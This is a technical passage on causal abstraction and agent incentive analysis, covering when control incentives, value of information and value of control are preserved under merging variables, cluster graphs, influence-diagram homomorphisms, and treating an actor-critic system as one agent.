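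### When an ICI carries over

In both examples, the merged variable has an ICI exactly when the pair has one as a whole. This holds more generally. The simplest case to prove is one in which the coarse model keeps X as a separate variable, whatever it does to the rest of the system. Assume four things:

- The map relabels the decision, the agent's observations and X one-to-one, and leaves utility unchanged.
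- Each optimal policy in either model corresponds to an optimal policy in the other.
- Under each optimal policy, the models agree in every background context when nobody intervenes, when someone sets D, and when someone sets X.
- The coarse model takes its distribution over background contexts from the fine model through τ_U.

Then X has an ICI in both models or in neither. To prove this, take an optimal policy π, an alternative decision d and a background context u, and compare u with the coarse context τ_U(u).

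1. Set D to d in both models. They agree in this context, so X takes corresponding values. Call the fine value x.
2. Go back to π and set X to x in the fine model and to its counterpart in the coarse one. The models agree again, so utility is the same in both. This utility is U_{X_d} in context u.
3. Follow π without any other intervention. The agent sees corresponding observations in both models, and utility is again the same.
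4. Average over the background contexts that produce a given observation pa_D. Both E_π[U_{X_d} | pa_D] and E_π[U | pa_D] come out the same in the two models.

If some observation and some d make these expectations differ in one model, their counterparts do so in the other. Since the optimal policies correspond, the condition "for every optimal policy" carries over too.

Nearly the same argument works when the coarse variable summarises a cluster of fine variables. In step 2, we set every variable in the cluster to the value it would have had under d, and set the coarse variable to the summary of those values. The coarse variable therefore has an ICI exactly when the whole cluster does, even if the summary assigns the same value to different states of the cluster. We can't infer from this whether an individual member of the cluster has an ICI, as the cases of cancelling and redundant effects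 show.

The assumption about utility needs to be this strong. Suppose X copies D. When X is 0, utility is 1, and when X is 1, utility is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Every policy earns 1 on average, and resetting X never changes that average, so there is no ICI. If the coarse model relabels the payoff of 2 as 3, choosing D = 1 earns 1.5 on average, and resetting X to 0 lowers this to 1. The relabelling therefore creates an ICI, even though it is one-to-one and preserves the order of payoffs. A change of units is harmless, as it is for VoI.

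Merging observations can also break the result. This would happen if a model merged the two types of user in the earlier example of the calm and inflammatory posts.

### Why matching every experiment may not be enough

The proof compares the two models one background context at a time, whereas exact transformations compare only probabilities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) separates the questions a coarse model might answer into three layers: what an observer would see, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened on the same occasion under a different intervention. It defines what it means for a coarse model to be right about each layer and shows how to construct one that is right about all three. VoC belongs to the layer of interventions, because someone could in principle carry out the agent's policy and its new function for X and measure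 the result. An ICI belongs to the counterfactual layer, which is why the two earlier mood models could differ on it even though they give the same results for every experiment.

*Nested counterfactuals*, such as U_{X_d}, look like a separate kind of quantity, but *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) proves that they can always be rewritten without nesting. In this case,

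P(U_{X_d} = y) = Σ P(U_x = y and X_d = x), summed over x.

Each term is the probability that two things hold in the same background context: utility would be y if X were x, and X would be x if the decision were d.

Statisticians studied mediation, or how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate variable, long before researchers applied it to incentives. Carey and colleagues note that an ICI on X amounts to a nonzero *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility through X, in some decision context, under every optimal policy. The effect that avoids X is the *natural direct effect*. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first published in 2001, Judea Pearl warns that data cannot in general determine the average direct effect.

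Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found exactly when experiments determine the effect along a chosen set of paths. For an ICI on X, the obstacle is any variable W that the decision affects and that affects utility both through X and by a route that avoids X. They call W a *recanting witness* because it must behave as if the decision had been d along the route through X, but as if the agent had followed its policy along the other route. If there is such a witness, some pairs of models give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. If there is none, and the background factors are independent, experiments determine the effect.

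The main example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. All these variables except headaches affect survival directly. If we treat AZT as the decision and survival as the utility, pneumonia is a witness for antibiotics because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Experiments therefore cannot in general determine whether antibiotics have an ICI. They can for painkillers, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

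To prove the result, Avin and colleagues built a pair of abstract models that can be read as a recommender choosing between a sport post and a politics post. The post affects the user's mood. The user's opinion of the site is good when the mood is cheerful and bad when gloomy. The user clicks if the mood is cheerful or the opinion is good, and otherwise clicks half the time. There are three equally common types of user.

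| User type | Model A, after sport | Model A, after politics | Model B, after sport | Model B, after politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gloomy | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| 2 | cheerful | gloomy | cheerful | gloomy |
| 3 | cheerful | gloomy | gloomy | gloomy |

In both models, two-thirds of users are cheerful after seeing sport and one-third after seeing politics, and every other experiment gives matching results. Sport gets a click with probability 5/6 and politics with probability 2/3, so the best policy is always to post sport.

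If each user keeps the mood that sport produces but gets the opinion that politics would have produced, the click rate rises to 1 in Model A. Politics always reverses the mood that sport produces in that model, so every user has either a cheerful mood or a good opinion. In Model B, the rate stays at 5/6 because users of type 3 are gloomy after either post. Avin and colleagues report both probabilities. By the definition of an ICI, opinion therefore has an ICI in Model A but not in Model B, although no experiment could tell the models apart.

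The effect that a coarse model gives depends heavily on how it treats the witness. Suppose a modeller drops mood, allows interventions only on the post, and has the user click whenever the opinion is good and half the time otherwise. This model reproduces the joint distribution of opinion and clicks after each post. But in it, giving users the opinion that politics would have produced lowers the click rate from 5/6 to 2/3. The model has an ICI on opinion, but the effect matches neither the rise in Model A nor the lack of change in Model B. Its graph contains no witness, so a reader could not detect the problem from the graph.

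Merging mood and opinion makes all of the post's influence run through one variable, and resetting that variable is equivalent to changing the post. The click rate falls from 5/6 to 2/3 in both models, so experiments can establish an ICI on the pair even though they cannot determine whether there is one on opinion alone. *Causal Abstraction* treats mediation analysis as a special case of abstraction, in which the coarse model is a chain of three variables like this one.

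An analyst could instead replace the ICI with something experiments can measure. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes *interventional* indirect effects, which researchers use when one mediator affects another. To calculate them, we give each user an opinion drawn at random from all those that the other post produces, rather than the one it would have produced in that user. In both models above, if everyone sees sport, the click rate is 17/18 when we draw from the opinions that sport produces and 8/9 when we draw from those that politics produces.

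An incentive defined this way would survive an exact transformation that kept the relevant variables and allowed the necessary interventions, but it would measure something different. Random draws break the link between a user's mood and opinion, so even drawing from sport's own opinions gives 17/18 instead of the actual 5/6. The new definition also gives an effect in Model B, where there is no ICI.

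*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) stays closer to the original question by supposing that an experimenter could divide a treatment into parts that act along different paths and set each part separately. That makes claims about the paths testable, but it doesn't help with a witness like mood. Both routes to the click pass through mood, so dividing the post into parts would not separate them.

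### Merging what an agent could control

VoC avoids these difficulties with counterfactuals, but merging can still change it. Suppose a safe opens only if two locks are open (U = 1 if M₁ = M₂ = 1, and 0 otherwise), and both are closed by default (M₁ = M₂ = 0). An agent that controls only one lock gains nothing, because the other stays closed, but an agent that controls both gains 1. The merged variable therefore has positive VoC even though neither lock does on its own, just as merging the two halves of a password creates VoI.

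If the merged variable has a distinct value for every combination of the original two variables' values, its VoC is at least as high as either original's, because an agent that controls it can change one original variable and let the other behave as before. ICIs don't follow this rule, because the agent influences both variables through a single decision and cannot hold one fixed. In the notification example, the merged variable has no ICI even though each original variable has one.

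VoC can change even for a variable that the coarse model leaves alone. The new function for X may use only X's existing direct causes, so merging those causes with other variables changes what the function can respond to. Let A and B be independent fair bits, let X copy A, and let utility be 1 if X equals B and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose the agent's decision has no effect. Utility averages 0.5, and no function of A can improve on this, so X has no VoC. If a coarse model merges A and B into a pair, the pair becomes a direct cause of X. The new function can then set X equal to B, which raises utility to 1 and gives X a VoC of 0.5. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction, and it keeps the variables X and utility as they were.

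Coarser causes can instead remove a VoC. In the blood test example from the discussion of VoI, the result is 2N + C, where N and C are fair bits and C shows whether the patient has an infection. Let X be an automatic prescription that could respond to the test but is currently always 0, and let utility be 1 if X equals C and 0 otherwise. Letting X depend on the test raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1, so X has a VoC of 0.5. If the coarse model reduces the test result to N, no rule based on it can do better than 0.5, so X no longer has a VoC. A constructive abstraction permits this reduction because the test has no effect on anything while the prescription ignores it.

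In both cases the new function for X acts like a second policy, with the direct causes of X as its observations. Preserving VoC therefore requires a condition close to the earlier one for VoI. The abstraction preserves VoC if it keeps the direct causes of X and if every policy, combined with every permitted function for X, has the same expected utility in both models. An ICI does not involve a new function for X, so keeping X and utility is enough to preserve it, given the other assumptions of the proof.

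### When a merged variable can be set in several ways

All of this assumes that setting the merged variable to a value has a definite effect. Total cholesterol is the standard counterexample, and Spirtes and Scheines illustrate it with hypothetical numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
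| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Total cholesterol can be set to medium in two ways, one resulting in a risk of 0.1 and the other in a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe the intervention's effect. An analyst could give the whole range, put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the target, or admit that the information is insufficient. The analyst could also give one possible answer as if it were the only one, which would be misleading. A randomised trial that changes total cholesterol by one particular method is misleading in this way, because its results don't show that another method would have had a different effect.

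The choice of answer affects VoC. The figures here are calculated from their numbers, with a utility of 1 for avoiding heart disease and 0 otherwise. In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Average utility is 0.516. Choosing the best setting for both types, high HDL and low LDL, raises it to 0.9, so the pair has a VoC of 0.384.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* offers a way to give total cholesterol a definite effect. In its *projected abstractions*, setting a coarse variable to a value means drawing at random from the fine values it covers, and the lost detail becomes part of the background factors. About 73% of people with medium cholesterol have the dangerous combination, so if we draw in the same proportions, setting the total to medium gives a risk of about 0.61. The best setting is then high, with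 a utility of 0.7 and a VoC of 0.184. The incentive to control cholesterol survives, but an agent that relied on this model would raise everyone's total to high, when the best outcome comes from a medium total with the right combination. If we instead kept the whole range of possible effects, the VoC would be between 0.184 and 0.384, depending on how the agent could reach a medium total.

Merging variables can remove an ICI. For example, a doctor might choose between two drugs, one that produces high HDL and low LDL and one that produces the reverse. The better drug gives a utility of 0.9. If the doctor still chooses that drug but the patient gets the HDL and LDL levels the other would have produced, utility falls to 0.2, so the HDL and LDL pair has a strong ICI. In a coarse model that merges the pair into total cholesterol, the level is medium after either drug, so total cholesterol has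 no ICI. This model needs a direct arrow from the drug to heart disease to predict the disease correctly, as though the drug worked by some means other than cholesterol.

This coarse model is an exact transformation if interventions are allowed only on the drug. It is not a constructive abstraction, because it merges values that have different effects. Its verdict can therefore differ from the verdict for the pair, which could not happen in the notification example.

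Setting a total is sometimes unambiguous. In another version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of the HDL and LDL levels that produce the total. Merging HDL and LDL then loses no information relevant to heart disease. But HDL in this example also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. If the objective changes to preventing that disease, setting the total to medium is ambiguous again.

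Spirtes and Scheines point out that totals of this kind are harmless only by coincidence. The risk has to be exactly the same for both ways of reaching a medium level, and the causal graph gives no reason to expect that. An analyst can't check this from data on the total alone, but one who measures HDL and LDL separately can test whether they still help to predict heart disease once the total is known.

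## What can be read from a graph whose nodes are clusters

Analysts seldom know the functions and probabilities behind the systems they study, so they usually work from the graph alone. A graph can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. When each node stands for a group of variables, ruling out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) for a node also rules it out for the variables inside, provided that the modeller draws every arrow required by the links between the groups' variables. For value of information (VoI), the same inference also depends on how much of each group the agent sees.

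### Cluster graphs

*Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for drawing graphs whose nodes are clusters. A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, in which no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. The modeller sorts the variables of a detailed graph into clusters and draws one node for each. An arrow goes from one node to another if any member of the first cluster has an arrow to any member of the second. The modeller leaves out arrows inside a cluster and draws a double-headed arrow between two clusters that share a hidden common cause.

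Some groupings are not allowed because they create cycles. In a medical example, the drug lisinopril affects sleep quality, blood pressure affects a patient's other illnesses, and medication history affects whether the patient takes lisinopril. If a modeller groups sleep quality with blood pressure, and other illnesses with medication history, the arrows run from the drug to the first cluster, then to the second, and back to the drug. Leaving sleep quality on its own and grouping the remaining background variables avoids the cycle.

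People often draw a cluster graph because they don't know which arrows run inside the clusters. The graph therefore represents every detailed graph that has the same arrows between clusters. Anand and colleagues proved that if a set of clusters Z d-separates X from Y in the cluster graph, then the members of Z d-separate the members of X from the members of Y in all these detailed graphs. If Z does not d-separate X from Y, their members are d-connected given Z in at least one of the detailed graphs, but that graph may not be the one that describes the actual system.

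They also proved that every model on a detailed graph has a counterpart on the cluster graph that gives the same probabilities for all counterfactuals about whole clusters. An ICI on a whole cluster is defined by such counterfactuals, so if the cluster graph rules out an ICI on a node, the corresponding cluster as a whole cannot have one in any model on the detailed graph.

### Control incentives on the members of a cluster

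If the cluster graph rules out a control incentive on a cluster, it also rules one out on each member. The argument assumes that the decision and the utility keep nodes of their own. Suppose the detailed graph has a directed path from the decision through a variable C to utility. When every variable on the path is replaced with its cluster, each arrow either becomes an arrow of the cluster graph or disappears because both its ends are in the same cluster. The result is a directed path from the decision through C's cluster to utility. So if the cluster graph has no such path, the detailed graph has none through any member of the cluster.

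A path in the cluster graph, however, may not correspond to any path in the detailed one. Suppose a recommender's posts affect a user's political stance (C₁), and the user's free time (C₂) affects clicks. The posts also affect clicks directly, but stance does not affect clicks and the posts do not affect free time. If a modeller merges stance and free time into "user state", the cluster graph contains the path

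posts → user state → clicks,

and so admits an ICI on user state. In the detailed graph, no path from posts to clicks runs through either variable.

This error goes further than the one in the opening example, where the posts could affect clicks through strength of feeling. Here there is no ICI even on the pair, because resetting both variables to the values they would have had after a different post changes only stance, which has no effect on clicks. A coarse model with the correct functions would also have no ICI on user state, although its graph admits one. Someone who knew only the cluster graph would still be right to leave the question open, because stance might affect how much free time people have, and that arrow inside the cluster would complete the path from posts to clicks.

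*Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that prevents false paths of this kind. A cluster is *coherent* if every outside variable with an arrow into it has a directed path, through members of the cluster alone, to every outside variable that receives an arrow from it. The cluster of stance and free time is not coherent, because no such path leads from posts to clicks. The paper proves that merging a coherent cluster never creates a cycle, and that one outside variable has a directed path to another after the merger exactly when it had one before.

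For variables outside a coherent cluster, the ICI criterion therefore gives the same result in both graphs. A path through the merged node in the coarse graph corresponds, by definition, to a real path through at least one member of the cluster, but not necessarily through all of them. In the opening example, stance and strength of feeling form a coherent cluster because posts affect clicks through strength of feeling, even though no such path runs through stance. Coherence is also of little use to an analyst who doesn't know what happens inside the cluster, and Anand and colleagues do not require it.

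### Arrows that the functions do not need

A missing path is informative only if the modeller has drawn every arrow that the cluster rule requires, and a modeller who starts from functions may draw fewer. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, compare the graphical and functional approaches. They call a map between two models consistent if the models give matching probabilities under every intervention on whole clusters.

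Schooltink and Zennaro proved that the coarse model's graph must be the cluster graph if a consistent map drops no variables and gives each combination of a cluster's values its own coarse value. Conversely, every cluster graph belongs to some consistent map of this kind. They assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph separates them, which excludes effects that happen to cancel.

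If the map merges values, the coarse functions may not use every arrow in the cluster graph. The coarse graphs in the notification and blood-test examples each left out one of these unused arrows, and so ruled out incentives that the detailed graphs admit. A modeller can avoid both errors by drawing all the arrows of the cluster graph, including those the coarse functions don't use.

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) extends these ideas to detailed models that each cover only part of a coarse one. For example, one team models hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, while another models wolves, eagles, two species of deer and squirrels. Both models fit into a coarse model of humans, predators, deer and squirrels. In an embedding, the coarse graph must be a cluster graph of the detailed one after both are restricted to the variables they have in common. If this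 graphical condition holds, some choice of functions makes the coarse model consistent with the detailed model. But a coarse model can be consistent at the level of functions and still violate the graphical condition, so checking that it predicts experiments correctly is not enough to show that its graph is safe for ruling out incentives.

### Leaving variables out of the graph

Sometimes a modeller wants to drop a variable rather than put it in a cluster. In an example from the 2024 paper, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. Nobody can measure the tar. Putting the tar in a cluster with either cause makes it impossible to intervene on that cause alone, and putting it with either effect makes that effect appear to cause the other.

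Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define partial cluster graphs, which may omit variables. Two clusters get an arrow between them if a directed path joins their members and passes only through dropped variables. They get a double-headed arrow if a dropped variable was a common cause of both. Dropping tar leaves an arrow from each cause to each illness and a double-headed arrow between the illnesses. The graph preserves every directed path between kept variables, so the absence of a path still rules out ICIs on the members of the remaining clusters. To apply the standard incentive criteria, a modeller can replace the double-headed arrow with an explicit unobserved node. Incentives on tar can't be read from this graph, because tar is no longer in it.

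The rule for dropped variables can give wrong answers about VoI when applied to a decision problem, as follows from the definitions. Suppose an infection affects a test result, a doctor sees the result and chooses a treatment, and the infection and the treatment determine the patient's recovery. Dropping the test creates an arrow from the infection straight to the treatment. This arrow is causally correct, because the infection does affect the treatment through the test. In an influence diagram, however, an arrow into a decision is an information link, so in the new graph the doctor knows whether the patient is infected, and no other symptom of the infection can have VoI. In the original problem, another symptom could be valuable if the test is unreliable. A modeller who plans to read incentives from the graph should therefore not drop observations in this way.

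### Clusters that the agent sees only in part

Clustering can cause the same problem without dropping anything. Suppose the observed clusters and the decision separate a cluster X from utility in the cluster graph. By the theorem of Anand and colleagues, the members of those clusters, together with the decision, separate every member of X from utility in the detailed graph. But the VoI criterion requires separation by what the agent observes, and the agent may observe only some of a cluster's members.

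The following examples are again derived from the definitions. Let X affect O₂, and let O₂ and the decision D affect utility. The agent sees O₁ but not O₂. If a modeller merges O₁ and O₂ into a node O, the cluster rule requires an arrow from O to D, because O₁ has one. The two graphs then give different verdicts on X:

| Graph | Path from X to utility | What the agent appears to see | VoI for X |
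|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | X → O₂ → U | O₁ | admitted |
| Merged | X → O → U | O, including O₂ | ruled out |

The graph that merges O₁ and O₂ into one node wrongly implies that X has no value of information (VoI). If X is a fair bit, O₂ copies it, O₁ is unrelated to both, and the agent earns 1 for matching O₂, then X has a VoI of 0.5 because the agent doesn't know O₂. The separation theorem still holds, since someone who knew both O₁ and O₂ would learn nothing more from X.

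This error could easily mislead a fairness review. The grade predictor's graph rules out VoI for race only because the predictor observes high school. But "high school" may cover both the type of school, which appears on the application form, and the quality of its teaching, which does not. If race affects the quality of teaching a student receives, the predictor could benefit from knowing the student's race, but the graph doesn't show this because it draws high school as one observed node.

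Leaving out the arrow from O to D because the agent doesn't see all of O can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose X and another variable C both affect O₁, and C also affects utility U. An agent that sees O₁ may be able to combine it with X to work out C, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. In the detailed graph, the path X → O₁ ← C → U is active because the agent observes the collider O₁. If the merged graph treats O as unobserved, the path is blocked and the graph wrongly rules out VoI for X.

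The simplest remedy is to give the observed and unobserved parts of a cluster separate nodes. This may take more than two nodes. If an observed variable affects an unobserved one, which affects another observed variable, grouping the two observed variables creates a cycle, so the modeller needs three nodes.

A modeller who cannot split the cluster O, perhaps because nobody knows which members the agent sees, can still draw two graphs, one where the agent sees all of O and one where it sees none. If both graphs rule out VoI for X, the detailed graph does too. Suppose that, given the agent's other observations, active paths joined O both to X and to utility. Joining these paths at O would give a path from X to utility. If both paths have arrows pointing into O, the combined path is active when the agent sees O, and otherwise it is active when the agent doesn't. Neither graph has an active path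 from X to utility, so O must be cut off from X or from utility. Which members of O the agent sees then makes no difference. This test works for a graph with one partly observed cluster.

Conclusions about value of control (VoC) can be wrong for the same reason, since the VoC criterion first removes the links from observations that appear useless. Suppose the agent in the first example also sees S, a noisy reading of O₂ that affects utility only through the agent's decision. The agent would benefit from making S more accurate, so S has VoC. In the merged graph, however, the agent already seems to see O₂, so the link from S to the decision is removed and the criterion rules out VoC for S. This cannot happen if the agent sees either all or none of each cluster, because any observation that is useless in the cluster graph then consists of variables that are useless in the detailed graph. In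 that case, if the cluster graph rules out VoC for a cluster, none of its members has VoC.

Positive VoI verdicts remain unreliable even for clusters that the agent sees in full or not at all, and coherence does not help. Suppose a device knows a person's age and sets the volume of a hearing aid. Age affects eyesight and hearing, eyesight affects the score on a reading test, and hearing affects how comfortable the volume is. Once the device knows the person's age, the reading score provides no further evidence about hearing. Merging eyesight and hearing into "senses" creates the active path

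reading score ← senses → comfort,

which makes the score look potentially valuable. The cluster is coherent, because age affects both the score and comfort through its members. Coherence protects directed paths, but information can also travel against the arrows.

### Influence-diagram homomorphisms

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define a map between diagrams that excludes partly observed clusters. They developed it to extend the VoI criterion to problems with several decisions. A diagram is *soluble* if, taking the decisions in some order, one can find the best rule for each without knowing the rules that earlier decisions follow. For these diagrams the criterion removes useless information links one at a time, since removing one may make another useless. The paper proves that a graph admits positive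 VoI for an observed non-decision variable exactly when its link to the decision survives. No complete criterion exists yet for insoluble diagrams, although Carey has extended the range of graphs for which the answer is known.

The difficult part of the proof is constructing a model in which a surviving observation X is valuable. With one decision, it is enough to reward the agent for matching a hidden bit that it can work out only with X. With two, the agent might also observe X at the later decision and earn the reward there whatever it did at the first, which would make X useless to the first decision. The construction therefore makes the first decision determine which of several other hidden bits the agent observes at the later one. The agent then has to report which bit it observed and that bit's value, and this report shows whether the first decision matched X.

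In a complicated graph, a single variable may have to play several roles in this construction. van Merwijk and colleagues give each role its own copy of the variable, build the model on the resulting, more detailed graph, and then transfer it to the original graph by merging the copies. The transfer works if the map h from detailed nodes to merged nodes is an *influence-diagram homomorphism*, which has to meet four conditions:

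- (a) It sends decisions to decisions, utilities to utilities and ordinary variables to ordinary variables.
- (b) Every arrow in the detailed diagram either becomes an arrow between the corresponding merged nodes or lies inside one of them.
- (c) If the merged diagram has an information link from h(N) to h(D), the detailed diagram has one from N to D.
- (d) If two decisions share a merged node, the detailed diagram has an arrow between them.

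Condition (c) rules out the error with O₁ and O₂. Because the merged diagram has a link from O to the decision, the condition requires O₂ to have a link to the decision in the detailed diagram, but it has none. Omitting the link from O would violate condition (b), which requires the merged diagram to keep the link from O₁. In a diagram with one decision, the agent must therefore see either every member of a cluster or none.

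The conditions are stricter for information links than for other arrows. A merged diagram may contain causal arrows that have no counterpart in the detailed one, and these only make it harder to rule out an incentive. An unnecessary information link is more dangerous because the agent then appears to know something it doesn't, which can make other observations look useless.

The equivalence lemma describes a merged model in which each merged node's value is a tuple of its members' values, except that merged utilities are added together. For any model and policy on the detailed diagram, the lemma gives a model and policy on the merged one under which each tuple has the same probability as the corresponding combination of detailed values, and total utility has the same distribution. Conditions (c) and (d) also ensure that policies correspond one to one, so the best achievable expected utility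 is the same in both diagrams. The earlier sufficient condition for equal VoI was designed to secure this property.

Lemma 12 of the paper draws the conclusion for incentives: if a variable x has positive VoI in the detailed model, the merged node X that contains it has positive VoI in the merged model. For a single decision, the proof compares four situations that differ only in which members of X the agent sees. Write V for the best achievable expected utility in each. Then

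V(all members) ≥ V(x and the others as before) > V(only the others as before) ≥ V(no members).

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that x is valuable. The other two hold because extra information cannot lower the best achievable utility. By the equivalence lemma, the first and last quantities equal the best expected utilities in the merged model with and without X, so X has positive VoI.

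By the lemma's contrapositive, if the merged graph rules out VoI for X, no model on the detailed graph can have positive VoI for any member of X. This is the guarantee a reviewer needs. It still holds when a modeller merges variables in stages, as long as each stage meets the four conditions, because homomorphisms can be chained.

Lemma 12 covers only mergers into tuples. It does not apply when the coarse model replaces a tuple with a total, an average or any other summary, because the summary may lose information. It also does not apply when the coarse diagram drops a variable, because h must map every detailed node to a coarse one. The lemma holds in only one direction. In the exclusive-or example, the merged pair has positive VoI although neither bit does alone.

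Van Merwijk and colleagues used the homomorphism to prove the VoI criterion, so they left its application to VoC and ICIs to future work. For single-decision diagrams, the path arguments above give part of the answer. If the merged diagram rules out an ICI on a merged node, conditions (a) and (b) are enough to rule it out for every member of that node, because they ensure that every directed path in the detailed diagram appears in the merged one. Ruling out VoC for every member also requires condition (c), which ensures that the merged diagram discards an observation only if the detailed one does.

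## When several decision-makers are merged into one agent

Earlier sections treated the recommender as one agent with one objective. Real systems often have several parts, each trained on a different objective, so representing such a system with a single decision node merges decision-makers. Merging them can change which incentives the diagram admits, even when the environment stays the same.

### An actor and a critic

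Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, examine a small example from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to act. An *actor-critic* system has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In the version that acts only once, there are six variables:

- A is the actor's action.
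- S is the state of the environment that results.
- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Q is the critic's list of predicted rewards, one for each action.
- Y is the prediction for the action the actor takes, Q(A).
- W is the critic's score, −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

The actor maximises Y and the critic maximises W, so neither has the reward as its utility. The graph contains the path A → S → R → W. Q and A also determine Y, which affects W.

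Kenton and colleagues compare three diagrams of this system.

| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | ICI on state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | A and Q | Y for the actor, W for the critic | undefined |
| Critic only | Q | W | ruled out |
| Coarse, with only A, S and R | A | R | admitted |

The critic-only diagram treats the actor's action as an ordinary variable. The only directed path from Q to W runs through Y, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state or the reward. Treating only the actor as an agent also rules out these ICIs, because the actor's utility is Y and the only path from A to Y is a direct arrow. Yet the system as a whole chooses actions for their reward and brings about particular states to get it.

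The coarse diagram reflects this. Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one, and otherwise 0. The expected reward is then 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1. If the agent takes action 1 but the state develops as it would have after action 0, the expected reward falls from 0.66 to 0.26, so the state has an ICI.

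Kenton and colleagues report that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in a private communication in 2019. He questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable, because the critic-only diagram looks like a reasonable model of the system but leads to the wrong conclusion about what the system is trying to influence.

They reply that the diagram is wrong. The actor adapts its behaviour to get a high Y, so a correct diagram at this level of detail has to show it as an agent. But ICIs are defined only for diagrams with one agent, so the definition can't be applied to the correct diagram. They call for a definition that works for several agents and captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. They also describe the coarse diagram as accurate but less detailed, and note that it gives the expected ICIs.

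This reply doesn't explain how a modeller could discover that the critic-only diagram is wrong without already knowing the answer, and it doesn't show that the coarse diagram is a legitimate simplification. Doing either requires a model of how agents choose their policies.

### Mechanism variables

Every ordinary variable in the model has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, and that of any other variable is its function or table of probabilities. Arrows between mechanisms show which ones respond to changes in others.

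Kenton and colleagues explain this with a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped to the opposite side with probability 0.75, going right would succeed only 30% of the time. A mouse that learned of the change would start going left, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of its position to its policy.

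The mouse has to be able to adapt to the change. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, including those in which the agent learns, whereas an ordinary intervention applies in a single round after learning has finished, when the policy can no longer respond. For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, adapting therefore means that training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues count the system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy alone, which stays fixed.

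Kenton and colleagues' method finds decisions and utilities by experiment. A variable is a utility if some policy responds to changes in its mechanism even after the experimenter removes the variable's effects on everything else. The mouse stops responding to the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, so position matters to it only as a means. The variable governed by the responding policy is a decision if the response disappears when that variable no longer affects anything. They proved that the method recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to changes in mechanisms.

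In the actor-critic system, the method identifies two agents. Swapping the two actions' effects on the state changes the critic's predictions from (0.26, 0.66) to (0.66, 0.26), and the actor switches from action 1 to action 0. But if the critic's predictions stay at (0.26, 0.66), the actor keeps choosing action 1 however the state behaves. The actor's policy therefore responds to the state's mechanism only through the critic's mechanism. The critic-only diagram cannot represent this dependence because it treats the actor's policy as a fixed part of the environment.

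Hammond and colleagues specify how agents respond through *rationality relations*, which list the policies an agent might adopt given all the other mechanisms. The usual relation is best response, under which an agent may adopt any policy that maximises its expected utility while the others' policies stay fixed. Since each agent's best policy can depend on the others' policies, several combinations of policies may satisfy these relations, or none may. A combination in which every agent plays a best response is a Nash equilibrium.

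### Abstractions that include policies

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends causal abstraction to models with mechanism variables. As in constructive abstraction, τ computes each coarse variable from its own cluster of fine variables, and the modeller may drop other fine variables. The map ω now translates settings of a cluster's mechanisms into settings of the coarse variable's mechanism, and it may be undefined for some settings of the cluster's mechanisms.

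Let 𝒫_F(m) be the set of probability distributions over fine states that can result from an intervention m on the fine mechanisms, with one distribution for each way the remaining mechanisms can settle. Define 𝒫_C in the same way for the coarse model. The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* if

τ(𝒫_F(m)) = 𝒫_C(ω(m)) for every m on which ω is defined.

The condition covers interventions on any combination of clusters, including no intervention, so both models must give the same outcomes after the agents have adapted. If the fine model has two equilibria with different outcomes, the coarse model must reproduce both.

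A *strong mechanised abstraction* also requires every setting of every coarse mechanism to correspond to some fine setting. This is weaker than Beckers and Halpern's "strong" abstraction, which derives ω from τ, whereas here the modeller chooses ω. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that any further restrictions on ω should depend on the application.

### Proving that the actor and critic form one agent

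Proposition 17 in the paper fills the gap in the reply to Christiano. It proves that the coarse actor-critic model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed one, and that the coarse model's decision-maker plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

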